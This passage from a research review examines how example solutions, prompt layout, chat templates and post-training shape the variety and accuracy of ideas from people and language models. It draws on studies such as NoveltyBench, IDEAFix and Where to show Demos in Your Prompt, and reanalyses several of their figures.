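Chan and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the list may have lowered people's scores. One is that no example scored above 80, so a person who started from an example could end up searching a mediocre area. But this limit was the same in every layout, so it can explain the list group's lower scores only if the list made people more likely to start from an example.

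The other reason is that people with the list had to work to convert text into positions on the grid before they could picture where the good scores were, while people with the embedded layout could simply look. Research on teaching materials has similarly found that people learn with less effort when text and diagrams are integrated. If the conversion takes too much work, people may settle for finding the example with the highest score, the one fact that is easy to get from a list.

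This explanation fits both the poor first clicks and the smaller number of people who built a picture. It also means that the two layouts differed in more than one way, since the list was separate from the problem and was text instead of a picture. A small map of the examples beside the grid would have tested these differences separately, because it would be a picture but not part of the problem. If people did as well with the map as with the embedded examples, the list's disadvantage would come mainly from having to convert it into a picture, not from its separation from the problem.

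### Related experiments

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published. The companion paper used the same kind of landscape but had a computer program search it using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far, checks the square with the greatest expected improvement, and repeats the process. The program takes coordinates directly as numbers, so it doesn't have to convert a list into a map.

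Kamrah and colleagues gave the program ten starting squares, either diverse or similar, on 1,600 landscapes. Diverse squares had no consistent advantage. They helped the program explore more of the grid, but similar squares gave it a better estimate of how quickly scores change over short distances. When the researchers fixed this estimate at its best value, diverse squares were better on every type of landscape.

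Examples that are close together can thus be useful for building a picture of the landscape, because they show how rough it is. Kamrah and colleagues predict that experts, who already know how a problem behaves, will benefit more from diverse examples than novices will. They also suggest combining nearby and diverse examples by choosing small clusters in different parts of the grid. The experiment with people didn't test either idea.

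Bako, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling How Examples Shape Visualization Design Outcomes*, studied a more realistic task: 32 designers sketched charts after choosing from a collection of 50 examples. Designers who brainstormed for 15 minutes before seeing the collection produced more designs, and the components of those designs varied widely. Designers also copied more ideas from examples whose data was structured like their own. The study suggests that the timing of examples can matter too, but it provides no evidence on how lists compare with embedded examples, because everyone browsed the examples in the same interface.

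### Would a model that reads only text have the same difficulty?

A text-only language model receives both a list and a grid as a sequence of tokens. In a grid with 100 columns, the squares to the left and right of an example are next to it in the text, but the squares above and below are about 100 positions away. The surroundings of an example in the grid are therefore less obvious to a model than to a person looking at a screen. A full grid would also need at least 10,000 entries, compared with ten in the list.

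Even so, models often answer spatial questions better when they have a map. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions of arrangements of up to eight objects and questions about where one object was in relation to another. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered 85.8% of the questions correctly from a description in words, 90.1% from a correct grid made of text characters, and 92.8% from both. Like the people with the list, it benefited from a map but had trouble making one. When it had to draw the grid itself before answering, it answered 83.8% correctly, and its drawings reflected only about half of the relations in the description.

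The difficulty varies between models. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 93.3% from the description and 92.7% from the grid. It seems to have got what it needed from the description alone, although it reached 97.0% with both. Newer and stronger models may have even less trouble with the conversion.

*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) compared several ways of giving a model the same spatial information, including prose, coordinates and text grids. Grids worked best overall. They improved accuracy by up to 42% on a test that required as many as ten steps of reasoning, but by only up to 5% on short descriptions of real scenes. A separate program drew the grids from relations that the model had extracted, so the model didn't have to draw them itself, which was hard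 for GPT-4.1.

Coordinates resemble the list in the treasure hunt more closely than a description in words does. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested them in a search task on a grid of letters. Replacing the grid with a list of each letter's row and column brought no significant improvement. Removing the spaces between the letters in the grid made accuracy fall more steeply, because the software that splits text into tokens then grouped several letters together. A change that a person would hardly notice can therefore affect a model's accuracy more than the choice between a grid and a list.

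These tests measure whether a model finds the one right answer, so they can't show whether a list would make its solutions less varied. They do suggest that a model could have some of the same trouble people have turning a description into a map. Most prompts with example solutions don't require this, because both the problem and the examples are in words. In the water office's prompt, a model can connect a shower head with the entry for the shower without a map. If people did worse with the list because they had to convert text into positions, there is little reason to expect the same effect in a prompt like this. The effect could carry over to text if they did worse because they picked one example from the list and started from it. Chan and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

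## Product ideas from language models with and without earlier solutions in view

Several research teams have used written requests like the water office's to study how varied a model's product ideas are. In some of their experiments, the model's context included examples written by people, and in others it included the model's own earlier ideas, either of which can influence the next idea.

### Three examples for GPT-4

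In *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, Ma, Grandi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people hired through Mechanical Turk on five design problems: a light exercise device for travellers, a device that spreads powder over a surface, a new way to measure time, a milk frother, and a machine that folds towels. The workers' solutions came from a 2019 study, so nobody had written them with a chatbot. GPT-4 produced 4,000 solutions in sets of 50, half under different sampling settings and half under different prompts.

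The basic prompt asked GPT-4 for five solutions and then, nine times, for five more, with all earlier requests and answers still in its context. The few-shot prompt added three solutions picked at random from the crowd's to every request. A note said that the examples were only for guidance and that "You do not have to mimic the solutions."

On average, the crowd's solutions were more diverse than GPT-4's under every prompt, with or without examples. Ma and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the examples narrowed or widened GPT-4's solutions. The improvements they highlight came from telling GPT-4 that it was an expert in far-fetched design ideas and from having it expand on each solution after it had listed all 50.

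The experiment is a weak test of examples. By the last request, GPT-4 had 45 of its own solutions in view under both prompts, so three from the crowd were a small addition. The note about not mimicking them may also have changed the answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this version dates from June 2023.

### One example for GPT-3

In an earlier experiment, *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models*, Ma, McComb and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison with an even older model, GPT-3. They asked it for 100 solutions to each of 12 design problems. They then repeated the request five times per problem, each time adding a different crowdsourced solution to the prompt, so that no single example would dominate the results.

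The researchers measured diversity by turning each solution into an embedding, reducing the embeddings to three dimensions, and calculating the volume of the smallest convex shape that contained all the points. They also tried adding a single adjective to the request, as in "100 unique design solutions".

| Source of the solutions | Average volume |
|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.294 |
| GPT-3, basic prompt | 0.259 |
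| GPT-3, one example | 0.200 |
| GPT-3, "unique" | 0.266 |
| GPT-3, "diverse" | 0.217 |
| GPT-3, "novel" | 0.186 |

One example reduced the average volume by almost a quarter. The volume fell on nine of the 12 problems, and the largest drop, from 0.400 to 0.167, was for a measuring cup for blind people. The volume also fell from 0.368 to 0.211 for a device that fetches a book from out of reach. Researchers had already used both problems to study fixation in human designers.

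This is the most direct evidence here that an example can narrow a model's ideas, but it is not strong. Twelve coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to three about 15% of the time, so the result could be due to chance. The basic prompt had only one set of solutions per problem, and one odd solution can greatly enlarge a set's volume. GPT-3 was also very sensitive to wording. Adding the word "novel" reduced the volume even more than adding an example did, and ending the request with a full stop made the solutions much shorter.

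Ma and colleagues noticed that the sets generated with an example contained many repetitions of one solution with small changes in the description. They didn't count how often GPT-3 reused features of the example, so the repeated solution may be unrelated to the example. The example also brought GPT-3's solutions closer to the crowd's, raising the average similarity between a crowd solution and GPT-3's nearest one from 0.75 to 0.80. Part of this increase may be due to style, because the crowd wrote longer descriptions than GPT-3 and the example made GPT-3's more detailed.

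The same risk arises when developers make synthetic training data by showing a model a few seed examples and asking for many more items like them. If the seeds narrow the output, reusing them for thousands of requests could leave whole types of item out of the data. Changing the seeds between requests is an obvious precaution, and Ma and colleagues did this on a small scale by using five examples per problem. But they measured the output from each example separately and averaged the results, so their figures don't show how varied the combined output would have been.

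### Why embedding distance can mislead

Both experiments measured diversity from embeddings, which reflect wording as well as meaning. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Yuting Deng, Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia, illustrates the problem with two pairs of fitness ideas. Two people suggested eating fruit every day, in different words, and the cosine similarity of their sentences was only 0.37. A language model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, and the similarity was 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. When similarity is converted to distance, the two versions of nearly the same advice are more than twice as far apart (0.63) as the two different products (0.29).

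People vary their wording more than models do, so embeddings can exaggerate how much more diverse people's ideas are. Deng and colleagues checked this by dividing the diversity gap between people and GPT-4o by the typical variation between samples, to put different measures on a common scale. The gap was 16.4 on an embedding measure that compares each idea with the average of all the others. It was between 5.0 and 6.8 on three measures based on categories of idea, and 4.6 on another embedding measure, which groups very similar ideas and counts the groups. Whether embeddings exaggerate the gap therefore depends on how researchers use them.

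Comparisons between prompts have the same problem. GPT-4's diversity scores were highest when it expanded on its 50 solutions in a second step. In that step, the researchers asked for more detail, reasoning and assumptions, but not for new solutions, so the extra text may have moved the embeddings apart while the products stayed the same. In *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions*, an earlier version of the GPT-4 paper, Ma, Grandi and colleagues (2024) report that their four measures of diversity mostly agreed, but all four used the same embeddings and could be wrong in the same way.

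### Ten ideas in one conversation

Deng and colleagues gave people and models the same task. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, with the earlier ideas still visible. They excluded anyone who had spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, in case that person had looked for help. They then ran 99 separate conversations with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, asking for one new idea at a time and keeping the earlier ideas in view.

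To avoid relying on embeddings, the researchers had a model sort every idea by fitness goal (nine categories), psychological need (nine) and product form (ten). Portable dumbbells for holidays, for example, count as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. They counted how many different combinations of goal, need and form appeared across all 990 ideas, and measured how quickly each conversation reached new categories. If the dumbbells came first and a jump rope that tracks progress came second, the rope would add three categories: endurance, progress and smart equipment. A kettlebell that tracks progress would then add none, because strength, progress and smart equipment had already appeared.

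People's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased GPT-4o's total only to 97, and at 2.0 the output was often garbled. But within a conversation, GPT-4o reached new categories as quickly as a person did, at about 1.02 per idea.

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference in totals to what they call knowledge partitioning. A birdwatcher and a software engineer know different things and so start from different ideas, while every conversation with a model starts from the same probabilities. The first ideas fit this explanation. Those from groups of ten people covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for groups of ten GPT-4o conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers tested in August 2026, the average was only 4.2, compared with the three that ten identical ideas would cover.

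### Personas and revision

If every conversation starts in the same place, giving each one a different persona should vary the starting points. Deng and colleagues tried this with 99 personas of founders and other well-known figures from the fitness business, such as the founder of Lululemon, and with 99 ordinary personas drawn at random from a public collection compiled for making synthetic data. The ordinary personas included a college student who enjoys Zumba and an award-winning ink chemist.

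They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model work through written steps. GPT-4o listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then wrote a sentence about each. The table shows the number of combinations in each full set of ideas and the number of new categories per idea within a conversation.

| | GPT-4o: combinations | GPT-4o: new categories per idea | GPT-5.6 Sol: combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol: new categories per idea |
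|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 89 | 1.02 | 68 | 0.99 |
| Famous personas | 164 | 0.99 | 172 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 0.88 | 198 | 0.82 |
| Chain of thought | 162 | 1.35 | 144 | 1.41 |
| Ordinary personas and chain of thought | 264 | 1.07 | 263 | 1.22 |

With ordinary personas, GPT-4o produced about as many combinations as people did, but the ideas within each conversation covered a narrower range, perhaps because the model gave ten answers in a row as the same character, such as an ink chemist. Chain-of-thought prompting widened that range, and with both methods GPT-4o produced more combinations than people did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, producing 63 combinations with the basic prompt and 274 with both methods.

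Whether a model with both methods produces more varied ideas than people depends on the measure. On the embedding measure that showed the largest gap between people and GPT-4o, people still scored higher, at 11.6 against 10.1. The categories also have weaknesses, since a model assigned them and a second model that repeated the work agreed on 77% of the labels. However, the ranking of the five methods was nearly the same with either model's labels.

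Deng and colleagues also had people follow the drafting and revision steps, which earlier studies had tried only on models. The 83 people in this group wrote ten short summaries, then revised them to be more distinct. They reached new categories at about the same rate as people who simply wrote ten ideas (1.04 per idea against 1.02). Deng and colleagues suggest that models can follow an instruction to move away from their earlier ideas more easily than people can.

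However, the chain-of-thought prompt also had GPT-4o write all ten ideas in one response, whereas under the basic prompt it wrote them one at a time. In a follow-up, the researchers gave GPT-4o the ten finished ideas from each original conversation and asked it to make them bolder and more different. Across 83 conversations, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 103, compared with 152 for the full chain-of-thought procedure. Revision alone therefore produced about a quarter of the improvement, and most of the rest probably came from planning ten short titles together. With ordinary personas, revision raised the total from 190 to 203, but the rate of new categories within a conversation didn't improve significantly.

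### Do the earlier ideas hold the model back?

GPT-4o and people both add about one new category per idea, out of a maximum of three, and Deng and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4o is as prone to fixation as people are. But a rate well below three can occur without any influence from earlier ideas. Someone who picked a goal, a need and a form at random each time, regardless of earlier picks, would sometimes repeat a category by chance and would average about 1.75 new categories per idea. The average would be lower still if some categories were more popular than others, as they are among fitness products.

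A better test would compare a conversation with the same number of ideas written without any earlier ones in view. Deng and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but their figures for first ideas allow a rough version. A ten-idea conversation that starts with three categories and adds about one with each further idea ends with about 12. Ten first ideas from separate GPT-4o conversations covered only 8.7. The difference is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 12 against 4.2. Both models therefore covered more categories when their earlier ideas were in view than when they started afresh each time.

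Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories, while one person's ten ideas covered about 12. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, exploring more within one conversation than across a group of fresh conversations. The equal rates for people and GPT-4o don't show this difference.

### Asking for a different answer

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two situations directly. It contains 1,100 requests with many possible good answers, such as suggesting a name for a horse or the best car to buy in 2023. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the requests themselves. For the car request, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper.

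Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. They trained a small model to make this judgement, using 1,000 pairs of answers they had labelled by hand. The model agreed with their labels on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. Established measures of text similarity did worse.

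By this count, ten independent answers from GPT-4o contained 2.9 different ones on average, and ten from Claude 3 Opus contained 2.0. Small models often gave more varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest, averaged 6.7 different answers, though their quality was lower.

The researchers then tried four ways of getting eight answers from each of three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Repeating the request gave little variety. Rephrasing it each time helped only slightly, and so did a general instruction to give every user a novel answer. When the researchers instead kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers.

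### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Deng and colleagues report that earlier ideas constrain a model, while Zhang and colleagues found that keeping earlier answers in view raised diversity to about the human level. These findings are mostly compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared a conversation with independent answers from the same model, while Deng and colleagues compared a conversation with a person's session and with a theoretical maximum. When Deng and colleagues' data are used to compare a conversation with independent answers, earlier ideas are also associated with more variety. In Troshin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, successive requests also produced more varied solutions than independent samples.

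The studies also define the human level differently. In *NoveltyBench*, it is the variety among the answers of eight people who each answered once, without knowing what the others had written. The model could see all its previous answers and was explicitly asked for something different. Deng and colleagues criticise comparisons of this kind, in which only the model gets extra help. In their own study, both people and models could consult their earlier ideas.

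A model's ideas can be as varied as people's within one conversation but much less varied across many. *NoveltyBench* doesn't test for this. In Deng and colleagues' pooled results, GPT-4o reached new categories as fast as people did within a conversation, but its 99 conversations together covered fewer than half as many combinations as people did.

The definition of a new answer also matters. For many *NoveltyBench* requests, such as naming a capital city in Africa, any answer that doesn't repeat an earlier one is new. But a product idea can differ from earlier ones and still share their design. The smart jump rope is a different product from the smart kettlebell, but it has the same sensors, app and appeal to people who like to track their progress.

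Earlier solutions can have different roles in a prompt. The request in *NoveltyBench* presents them as answers to avoid, and Deng and colleagues' request for a "new idea" implies this less strongly. In a few-shot prompt, an example solution is usually meant to be imitated. This difference may explain why one example appeared to narrow GPT-3's solutions while earlier answers widened those of later models. But the experiments also used different models, tasks and measures, and none of them showed a model the same solutions both as examples to follow and as answers to avoid.

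### Which instructions make ideas more original

Single adjectives in the prompt seem to have no reliable effect. With GPT-3, "unique" gave the widest range of solutions and "novel" the narrowest. With GPT-4, Ma and colleagues found that "novel" and "creative" did somewhat better than "unique" and "diverse".

Carichon and colleagues tested longer instructions in *IDEAFix*. They wrote 81 short design tasks, made six variants of each by adding adjectives, and combined them with 25 prompts. Two prompts were plain requests used as a baseline, nineteen followed established creativity methods such as brainstorming, and four were new and written for language models. They gave the tasks to five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

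They scored an idea's novelty by the distance between its embedding and that of the nearest idea from the plain requests. Two of the prompts written for models did best, along with a version of brainstorming that invited bold, unconventional and even absurd solutions. One of the two told the model to go "outside conventional categories of ideas", and the other asked for wild, futuristic or playful directions. Both were only a few sentences long, but prompts that took the model through the steps of a more elaborate method mostly did no better. The main text reports that every method beat the plain requests, but the appendix says that several, including Design Thinking, struggled to do so significantly.

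Asking a model for wild ideas may also change how it describes ordinary ones. All the originality and diversity scores came from embeddings, so some of the improvement could be a change of vocabulary. Human judges would have to rate the ideas to settle this.

Ideas that were more novel were sometimes less diverse. Among the five models, Qwen3-30B ranked second for novelty and last for diversity. Adding a surprising adjective to a task made the ideas more novel and less diverse, perhaps because it sent all of them in the same unusual direction. When people see an example, their ideas also tend to become more novel but cover fewer categories.

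Even with the better prompts, the five models' ideas remained similar. Digital technology featured heavily in their most common keywords, whatever the task. Carichon and colleagues conclude that prompting can improve individual ideas without solving this problem. They didn't test Deng and colleagues' method of giving each conversation a different persona, which more directly addresses the tendency of separate conversations to begin the same way.

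Instructions seem to work better when they identify what the model should avoid. In *NoveltyBench*, asking for something different from the answers already in the prompt helped a lot, while a general request for unique answers helped little. One of *IDEAFix*'s best prompts ruled out conventional categories, although the model had to infer what those were. Designers also seem to copy less when told exactly what to leave out.

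### Should this be called fixation?

Researchers often use "fixation" to describe something models do even without an example solution. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, define it as a restricted exploration of possible designs that leads to repetitive results. They attribute it mainly to imbalances in the training data, but also to the model's architecture and how people write prompts. To study it, they had ten novice designers design office chairs with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, then asked whether they had noticed repetition.

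There are reasons to use the word "fixation" this broadly. A designer who keeps getting the same chair from a model has the same problem whatever the cause. Human designers fixate on what they already know as well as on examples they have just seen. The comparison with people has also been useful because it led researchers to try creativity methods as prompts.

The disadvantage is that "fixation" then covers both a model's ordinary narrowness and any further narrowing that an example causes. GPT-4o's repeated recommendation of one car is narrow, but the prompt contained no earlier car for it to copy. If researchers call this fixation, they need another word for the effect of adding an example, which a prompt writer can change.

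Deng and colleagues' argument is closer to the narrower meaning, because it concerns how earlier ideas affect later ones. They suggest that a first idea for a smart device with progress tracking makes more sensors and apps likely. This is plausible given how models generate text, and it may well happen in particular conversations. But a conversation covered more categories than the same number of fresh starts, and it should have covered fewer if this were the main effect. The earlier ideas may make similar products more likely while the request for a new idea makes them less likely, with the request usually having the stronger effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to count how often particular features of the first idea return.

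The persona results are better evidence that prompt content can narrow a conversation, because the researchers added only the persona and the rate of new categories fell. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 0.90 to 0.68 new categories per idea. But a persona isn't an example solution, and a model that stays in character is following its instructions.

Only the GPT-3 experiment compared the same request with and without someone else's solution and reported the effect on the range of ideas. Its result is consistent with fixation, but showing fixation would also require evidence that GPT-3 copied features of the example. Ma and colleagues published both the crowd's solutions and GPT-3's, so someone could still check for copying.

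## The same examples moved or reformatted

The GPT-3 experiment compared prompts with and without an example. Other researchers have kept the examples the same and changed only their position or format, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from that change.

### Two solved examples, written inline or as chat turns

Llama-3.2-3B's steep fall in accuracy with inline examples in *Measured or Real?* came from one of four instruction wordings. The table shows the range across all four wordings for the models tested in both formats. The test was ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice questions on school science.

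| Model | No examples | Two examples inline | The same two as chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.1–88.3% | 36.6–78.2% | 89.3–89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.9–69.3% | 26.8–40.5% | 71.9–74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.3–70.4% | 46.3–59.2% | 72.9–73.6% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.0–87.1% | 87.6–88.0% | 87.9–88.2% |

Inline examples made three of the four models less accurate than no examples did, while the same examples as chat turns made all four more accurate. Llama-3.2-3B did worse with inline examples and slightly better with chat turns, so whether examples appear to help it depends on which format is tested. Chat turns also made the wording of the instruction matter much less. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy varied by 20 points between wordings without examples, but by about 2 points with chat turns.

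The format can also change which model appears better. Averaged over the four wordings, Llama-3.2-3B is 1.8 points ahead of Falcon3-3B without examples, 20.9 points behind with inline examples, and 1.4 points ahead with examples formatted as chat turns.

The researchers also compared 15 models on up to four benchmarks, with no examples and with two inline examples. The order clearly changed in only 16 of the 270 pairwise comparisons, and 15 of those involved Llama-3.2-3B, which had trouble with the inline format. In one of them, Qwen2-1.5B went from 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B without examples to 16.6 points ahead with them. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal, so the researchers recommend comparing models separately within each setting. They didn't test Qwen2-1.5B with chat turns.

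It isn't clear why the inline format lowered accuracy so much. A model would score badly if it fixated on the answer letters in the examples, but also if it lost track of which question to answer. The reported results give only accuracy, so they don't show whether the wrong answers matched the letters in the examples.

Chan and colleagues would call both formats lists, so results can differ by more than 50 points between two kinds of list. An experiment that gave a model the list as chat turns but the embedded examples in a single message would mix the effect of embedding with that of the message format.

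### One block of five examples in four positions

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested an unchanged block of five solved examples in four positions: the start or end of the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the start or end of the user's message, which follows it. In the last position, the examples come after the question.

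They tested ten open models, the largest with 72 billion weights, on eight tasks. The accuracies below are their published scores averaged over the ten models, for exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), science questions (ARC), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD).

| Position of the examples | MMLU | ARC | AG News | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% | 79.5% | 80.4% | 62.7% |
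| End of system prompt | 69.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% | 62.7% |
| User's message, before the question | 68.7% | 79.7% | 79.6% | 61.4% |
| User's message, after the question | 45.2% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 46.7% |

These averages support putting examples before the question, but not Cobbina and Zhou's more specific conclusion that examples work best at the start of the prompt. On MMLU, the three positions before the question did not differ significantly from one another, and all three did significantly better than the position after it.

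Individual models varied more. On ARC, Mixtral 8x7B scored 66% with the examples at the start of the system prompt and 80% with them at the end. Qwen 72B scored between 81% and 83% on MMLU wherever the examples were. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B scored highest, 42, with the examples after the question, and 12 with them just before it. That score measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, so it may partly reflect how the model wrote out its solution.

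Cobbina and Zhou suggest two causes. These models process text from left to right, so early text may have more influence on what follows. Examples may also have usually appeared in the same place in the models' training data.

Some of the lowest scores suggest that the prompt was hard to follow. Cohere 8B fell from 93% to 5% on MMLU when the examples came after the question, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. In this layout, the prompt ends with a solved example instead of an open question. The model may have responded to the example, or answered in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. Neither would be evidence that the examples had narrowed the model's answers.

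### Many answers can change while accuracy stays level

Cobbina and Zhou use two measures:

> accuracy change = accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples
>
> prediction change = number of answers that flip ÷ number of questions

They define a flip as a change from the answer given with the examples in their usual position, just before the question. But their tables also report flips for that position, and the numbers are consistent with a comparison to the answers given without examples.

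On 200 MMLU questions, Llama 3 3B got about 112 right without examples. When the examples came just before the question, 20 wrong answers became right and 18 right answers became wrong, leaving about 114 right. The examples changed 38 of the 200 predictions (19%) but raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, so comparing only the accuracy scores would make the examples seem to have almost no effect.

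The published prediction change may be lower than the true share of answers that changed. For the multiple-choice tasks, it equals the share of answers that became right plus the share that became wrong, so it seems to leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

The model answered about 132 of the 200 questions correctly with at least one of the two prompts, compared with 112 or 114 with either one alone. Some of the extra right answers will be lucky guesses, but the examples may also have changed which questions the model could solve without making it better overall.

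Accuracy limits how many answers can flip. If a model gets 95% of questions right with both prompts, at most 5% of its answers can change from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, so the prediction change can't exceed 10%. At 50% accuracy, every answer could flip. Cobbina and Zhou report that larger models' answers are generally more stable, but those models are also more accurate on several of the tasks, so some of the extra stability follows from this limit.

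The flip counts conflict with one of the study's tables, which puts average MMLU accuracy without examples at 34%. If that were right, examples before the question would have added about 35 points. The flip counts imply that accuracy without examples was about 69%, and that the examples added almost nothing. The comparison between positions doesn't depend on accuracy without examples, but we can't tell from the study how much the examples helped.

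All the models in these two studies are open, and small or old by the standards of late 2026. The *BOP-Refer* results show that examples can still affect frontier models, but those results come from removing examples, not moving them. Qwen 72B's steady scores on MMLU suggest that stronger models may be less sensitive to where examples are placed, but Llama 3 70B's results on mathematics show that size alone doesn't guarantee this.

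### Chat formatting makes answers less varied

Both of these studies took one answer per question, with no randomness, and scored whether it was right. A flipped answer therefore shows that a new prompt changed the model's response, but not whether it widened or narrowed the range of responses the model would give.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of a model's answers, but it changed the chat formatting, not the examples. It compared requests wrapped in the full chat template, which adds special markers around messages, with the bare instruction.

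The experiment covered five small open models and nine tasks. In six of the tasks, such as explaining how muscles grow or continuing a story, each model responded ten times to each of 512 prompts. In the other three, each model wrote 1,024 news stories, 1,024 travel recommendations and 1,024 book recommendations. Answers to the bare instruction were more varied than answers with the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B, the average embedding distance between continuations of the same short story was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

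Yun and colleagues measured the variety of book recommendations with entropy, the logarithm of the effective number of titles. Llama-3-8B's entropy rose from 1.5 to 4.0. If they used natural logarithms, this is like going from about 4 equally common titles to about 56.

To find out which part of the template matters, the researchers tried two intermediate versions. One kept the template's layout but replaced the special markers with meaningless ones. The other labeled the messages with only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both gave somewhat more varied answers than the full template but less varied answers than the bare instruction. This suggests that the layout of a conversation narrows the answers, even without the exact markers from training. The template also made the model's token choices more predictable early in the answer.

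Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking for variety had mixed results. For one Llama model, the request raised the entropy of travel recommendations from 2.1 to 3.5, above the 3.1 for the bare instruction. It barely changed the variety of story continuations, and it reduced the entropy of book recommendations from 2.2 to 1.0.

Some of the variety without the template may be of little use. A model given only a bare instruction may continue the text instead of answering the request, and embedding distance would count a rambling continuation as variety. The quality results are partly consistent with this. Yun and colleagues trained a Llama-3.2-3B model on templated conversations and tested it in both formats. It scored 39% on school mathematics with the template and 24% without. On instructions that software can check, such as a required format,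 it scored 31% with the template and 16% without. On programming, it did better without the template, scoring 30% compared with 16%.

They also sampled up to 32 responses to each of 805 general requests and had another model choose the best one. More samples improved the results in both formats, but the template gave better results at every number of samples. The extra variety therefore didn't produce a better best answer, at least by the other model's judgement.

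This loss of quality may come mostly from using a format that the model didn't see in training. When the researchers both trained and tested the same model with plain instructions, it scored 44% on mathematics and did better than the templated model on the general requests. Its answers were also more varied in most tasks, but its programming score fell to 13%.

Given these results, chat-turn examples might narrow a model's answers more than inline ones, because each example adds another pair of marked messages. Yun and colleagues didn't test this, and their results don't imply it. A prompt with inline examples normally has a template around it too, as it did in *Measured or Real?*, so both formats would start from the narrower range of answers. The extra markers might narrow it further or make no difference.

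### Answers are already narrow before anyone adds an example

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. It also makes the model's answers much less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this loss stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from the versions with 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories.

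Of the two main versions, Think writes out its reasoning before it answers and Instruct answers directly. Both went through the same three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check. The table shows how much variety, measured by embedding distance, changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

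| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Think lost most of its variety in the first stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its example answers, which came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the versions also differed in other ways. For example, Instruct's training started from a copy of Think that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and recovered some of the lost variety.

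The researchers also calculated the Vendi score, the effective number of different answers, for each set of 16. It averaged about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the fully trained versions. On one set of school mathematics problems, it was only 1.3 for Think. These scores show that 16 samples may contain little more variety than one. They are based on graded similarities between embeddings, so two different stories about the same subject count as partly the same, and the scores are not counts of solution types.

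Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. The researchers therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on tasks with checkable instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one programming test. Post-training thus made the programming answers more alike mostly by removing mistakes, but it also removed many correct ways of following instructions.

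Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety. But they solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues also made Think skip its reasoning, to test whether writing it out had narrowed the final answers. They report that this never restored variety, but their detailed results for summaries contradict that. Embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of online posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 on summaries of news articles. The news summaries also became much worse, so some of their added variety may come from poor summaries. On most other tasks, variety changed little.

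The study didn't vary examples in the prompt, but it shows that their effect will be hard to detect on some tasks. When 16 mathematics answers already have an effective number of 1.3, an example can hardly make them more alike, because the minimum is 1. Stories score about 2.6 after post-training and 6.9 in the base model, which leaves more room for an example to narrow them. An example that appears harmless in mathematics could therefore narrow a model's stories, and the same example could have a larger effect on a base model than on the assistant made from it.

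## Worked solutions given to reasoning models

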